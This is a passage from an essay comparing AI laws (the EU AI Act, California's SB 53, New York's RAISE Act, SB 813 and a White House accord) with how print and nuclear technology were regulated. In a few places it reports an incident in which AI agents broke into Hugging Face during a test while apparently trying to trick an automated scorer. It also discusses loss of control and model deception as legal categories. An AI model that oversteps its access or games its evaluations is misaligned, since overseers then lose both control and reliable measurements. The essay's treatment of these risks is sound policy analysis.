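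*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) makes a different objection, that slow adoption is a fact about institutions rather than the technology they adopt. A technology could take 50 years to spread and still be unlike any before it. The objection is correct, but it matters less for law than it seems, because legislators mainly need to know how much time they have and how bad the worst harm could be.

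Some of the disagreement can be tested. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This is evidence against the prediction but doesn't refute it, because Narayanan and Kapoor had already noted that people often give to charity willingly.

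The journalist Derek Thompson accepts much of their economics. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), he notes that American unemployment was still below 5% three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared. But he thinks AI's dangers can surprise even its developers, and that this justifies "extraordinary" rules to stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

In their second essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan replied that an intervention is more extraordinary if it restricts people before there is evidence of harm, burdens people who did not cause the harm, or bypasses the normal process of making laws. The more of these apply, the stronger the justification must be. By this test, the most extraordinary American measure of early 2026 was probably the action against Anthropic, which no AI law had authorised.

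The Hugging Face break-in was a harder case for them. In 2025 they had argued that a system that takes its orders too literally would fail in minor tasks, and that its owners would redesign it before trusting it with important ones. In July 2026 the agents did their damage during a test. In September the two responded with *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, which says that known methods would have prevented the break-in but that controlling more capable agents is not a solved problem. They want AI companies to be liable for what their agents do and to meet standards for how they are run. These rules would apply to developers but wouldn't limit who may become one.

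### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, combines several types of rule. Article 5 bans selling or using systems that score people on their social behaviour and then treat them badly in unrelated situations, that predict crimes from a personality profile alone, or that read employees' emotions at work except for medical or safety reasons. The maximum fine for breaking these bans is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

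The Act also limits the government. Police may use live facial recognition in public places only for a few purposes, such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack. This is close to what Patel wants, although the Act exempts the armed forces and national security agencies.

The Digital Omnibus, which amended the EU AI Act in July 2026, bans AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026, according to The National Law Review. These bans do not conflict with Narayanan and Kapoor's case for treating AI as a normal technology, because their argument does not extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes, as a reviewer for the legal website Jotwell notes.

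For "high-risk" uses, the Act sets requirements for the product. A company that sells software for sorting job applications must test it, document how it works, and design it to keep records and allow human oversight. Similar rules apply to AI used in credit scoring, schools, border control and medical devices. The Omnibus postponed these requirements to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, partly because the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow were not ready.

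Narayanan and Kapoor object that risk varies more within a field than between fields, since a hiring department may use AI to reject candidates or just to read scanned letters. The Act partly allows for this by exempting systems that perform only a narrow procedural task. A more basic difficulty is that the maker of a general-purpose model, unlike the maker of a toaster, doesn't know all the ways it will be used. This is why the Act has a separate chapter for such models.

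### The threshold for large models

Under Article 51, the law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then test the model for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. A common estimate of the training compute is:

operations ≈ 6 × weights used for each token × tokens of training data

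Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, had 405 billion weights and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.8 × 10^25 training operations, well above the European threshold. DeepSeek's V3, the model underneath R1, used only 37 billion of its weights for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold. A law that relied on this number alone would have missed R1, which surprised US policymakers in 2025.

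The Commission, the EU's executive, can therefore add a model below the threshold for other reasons, such as its abilities or number of users. It can also change the threshold, and will have to if training keeps getting more efficient.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had powers to enforce these duties, none of which METR had at OpenAI. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and ask for access to the source code. It can order a developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine the developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

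But the Act targets models that companies put on the European market, and it generally exempts research and testing before then. The Commission probably could not have inspected the unreleased research model that carried out most of the July attack. Recalling a model also does little once people have downloaded its weights.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure. Llama 3.1 falls below this threshold. The heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects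 employees who report dangers.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of a few causes, such as a model helping with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. This definition is narrower than those Patel feared legislators would write.

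New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature's June 2025 version would have banned large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version dropped that ban and follows California's approach, but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. WXXI News reports that developers must register from November 2026. Officials can use the register to identify developers, but they would need a licensing system to turn one away.

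Both laws contain much of what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, namely transparency, incident reports and, in California, whistleblower protection. They single out large developers, as a nuclear regulator would, but let those developers build and release what they like.

California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, $1 million is 0.005% of revenue, while the European maximum of 3% would be $600 million. The low state maximums weaken the incentive to take care, much as limited assets do in Shavell's model, although damage to a company's reputation may matter more than the fine.

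### Private auditors and the White House accord

Another California bill, SB 813, was meant to combine audits with liability. In the version that Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, the state would approve private organisations to certify AI models. A developer sued over an injury or property damage could use its certificate as a defence.

The Stationers' Company is an awkward precedent for the auditors in SB 813, because it was also a private body that carried out inspections for the state in return for a legal privilege. The auditors would have been independent of the companies they certified, at least formally, but developers would have paid for the certificates and could have chosen a lenient auditor. The bill would also have made it harder for people harmed by a certified model to get compensation, even when the auditor had certified it by mistake.

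On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, the companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord has no legal force, although NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it "morally binding".

These measures resemble American accounting law more than anything in the history of print or nuclear weapons. After the energy company Enron collapsed in a fraud, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It requires listed companies to have internal controls over their accounts, an independent auditor and an audit committee on the board. Executives who knowingly certify false accounts can go to prison. The accord has the same three elements but no prison penalty, and AI auditors have no standards as settled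 as those used in accounting.

### Sorting the provisions

The table compares each provision with how governments came to regulate print, by punishing misuse, and how they regulate nuclear technology, by controlling the makers or the inputs.

| Provision | Type of rule | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| EU bans, such as social scoring | Banned use | Print, although the ban also covers selling the system |
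| EU duties for high-risk uses | Duty on a product | Neither; product safety law |
| EU duties above 10^25 operations | Duty on developers above a compute threshold | Nuclear in part: the input identifies the maker, but nobody rations it |
| Commission's power to inspect and withdraw models | Inspection and recall | Nuclear in part; also product safety law |
| California's SB 53 | Duty on developers above compute and revenue thresholds | Nuclear in part: declarations, but no routine inspectors |
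| New York's RAISE Act | The same, with registration | Nuclear in part |
| California's SB 813, as introduced | Audit, with a defence against liability | Print in part: the Stationers' Company |
| White House accord | Voluntary audit | Neither; company accounting |

Most of the provisions in these measures require a company to examine its own product and report what it finds, even if nobody has misused it. None of the measures requires a licence to train a model or limits how much compute a developer may buy. The nearest American equivalent to uranium controls is the export rules for chips, which belong to trade law.

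Product safety law is the largest part of AI law that follows neither comparison. It lets anyone make a toaster or a medical device but requires the maker to show that it is safe enough before selling it. Censors judged what a book might make its readers think, and nuclear inspectors check whether material has gone missing. Product safety law is difficult to apply to AI because it relies on tests that predict how a product will behave. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025) makes a related objection to comparing AI with electricity, which is that AI is far harder to know.

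The EU is also expanding liability for defective products. It dropped a proposed directive on AI liability in 2025, but its revised Product Liability Directive, which member states had until 9 December 2026 to adopt, treats software as a product. Under the directive, a person injured by defective software does not have to prove that its maker was careless. SB 53, by comparison, gives people harmed by a model no new right to sue.

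### Early enforcement

There seems to be no public record of a fine under SB 53 or under the Commission's new powers over general-purpose models. The Commission had held those powers for only a few months by the end of 2026, so the lack of fines is weak evidence of how strict it will be.

In February 2026 The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking California's SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had classed the model as high-risk for cybersecurity, and the group said the company's published plan therefore required extra safeguards against the model acting contrary to instructions. According to Fortune, OpenAI answered that the plan required these only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods, and that the plan's wording had been unclear. Because SB 53 holds developers to their own plans, a company that promises less, or promises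 it vaguely, runs less risk of breaking the law.

The law's definition of an incident is also narrow. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The agents that broke into Hugging Face injured nobody, and METR found they were mostly trying to trick an automated scorer. OpenAI published a long account of the break-in, but SB 53 probably did not require it to report the incident.
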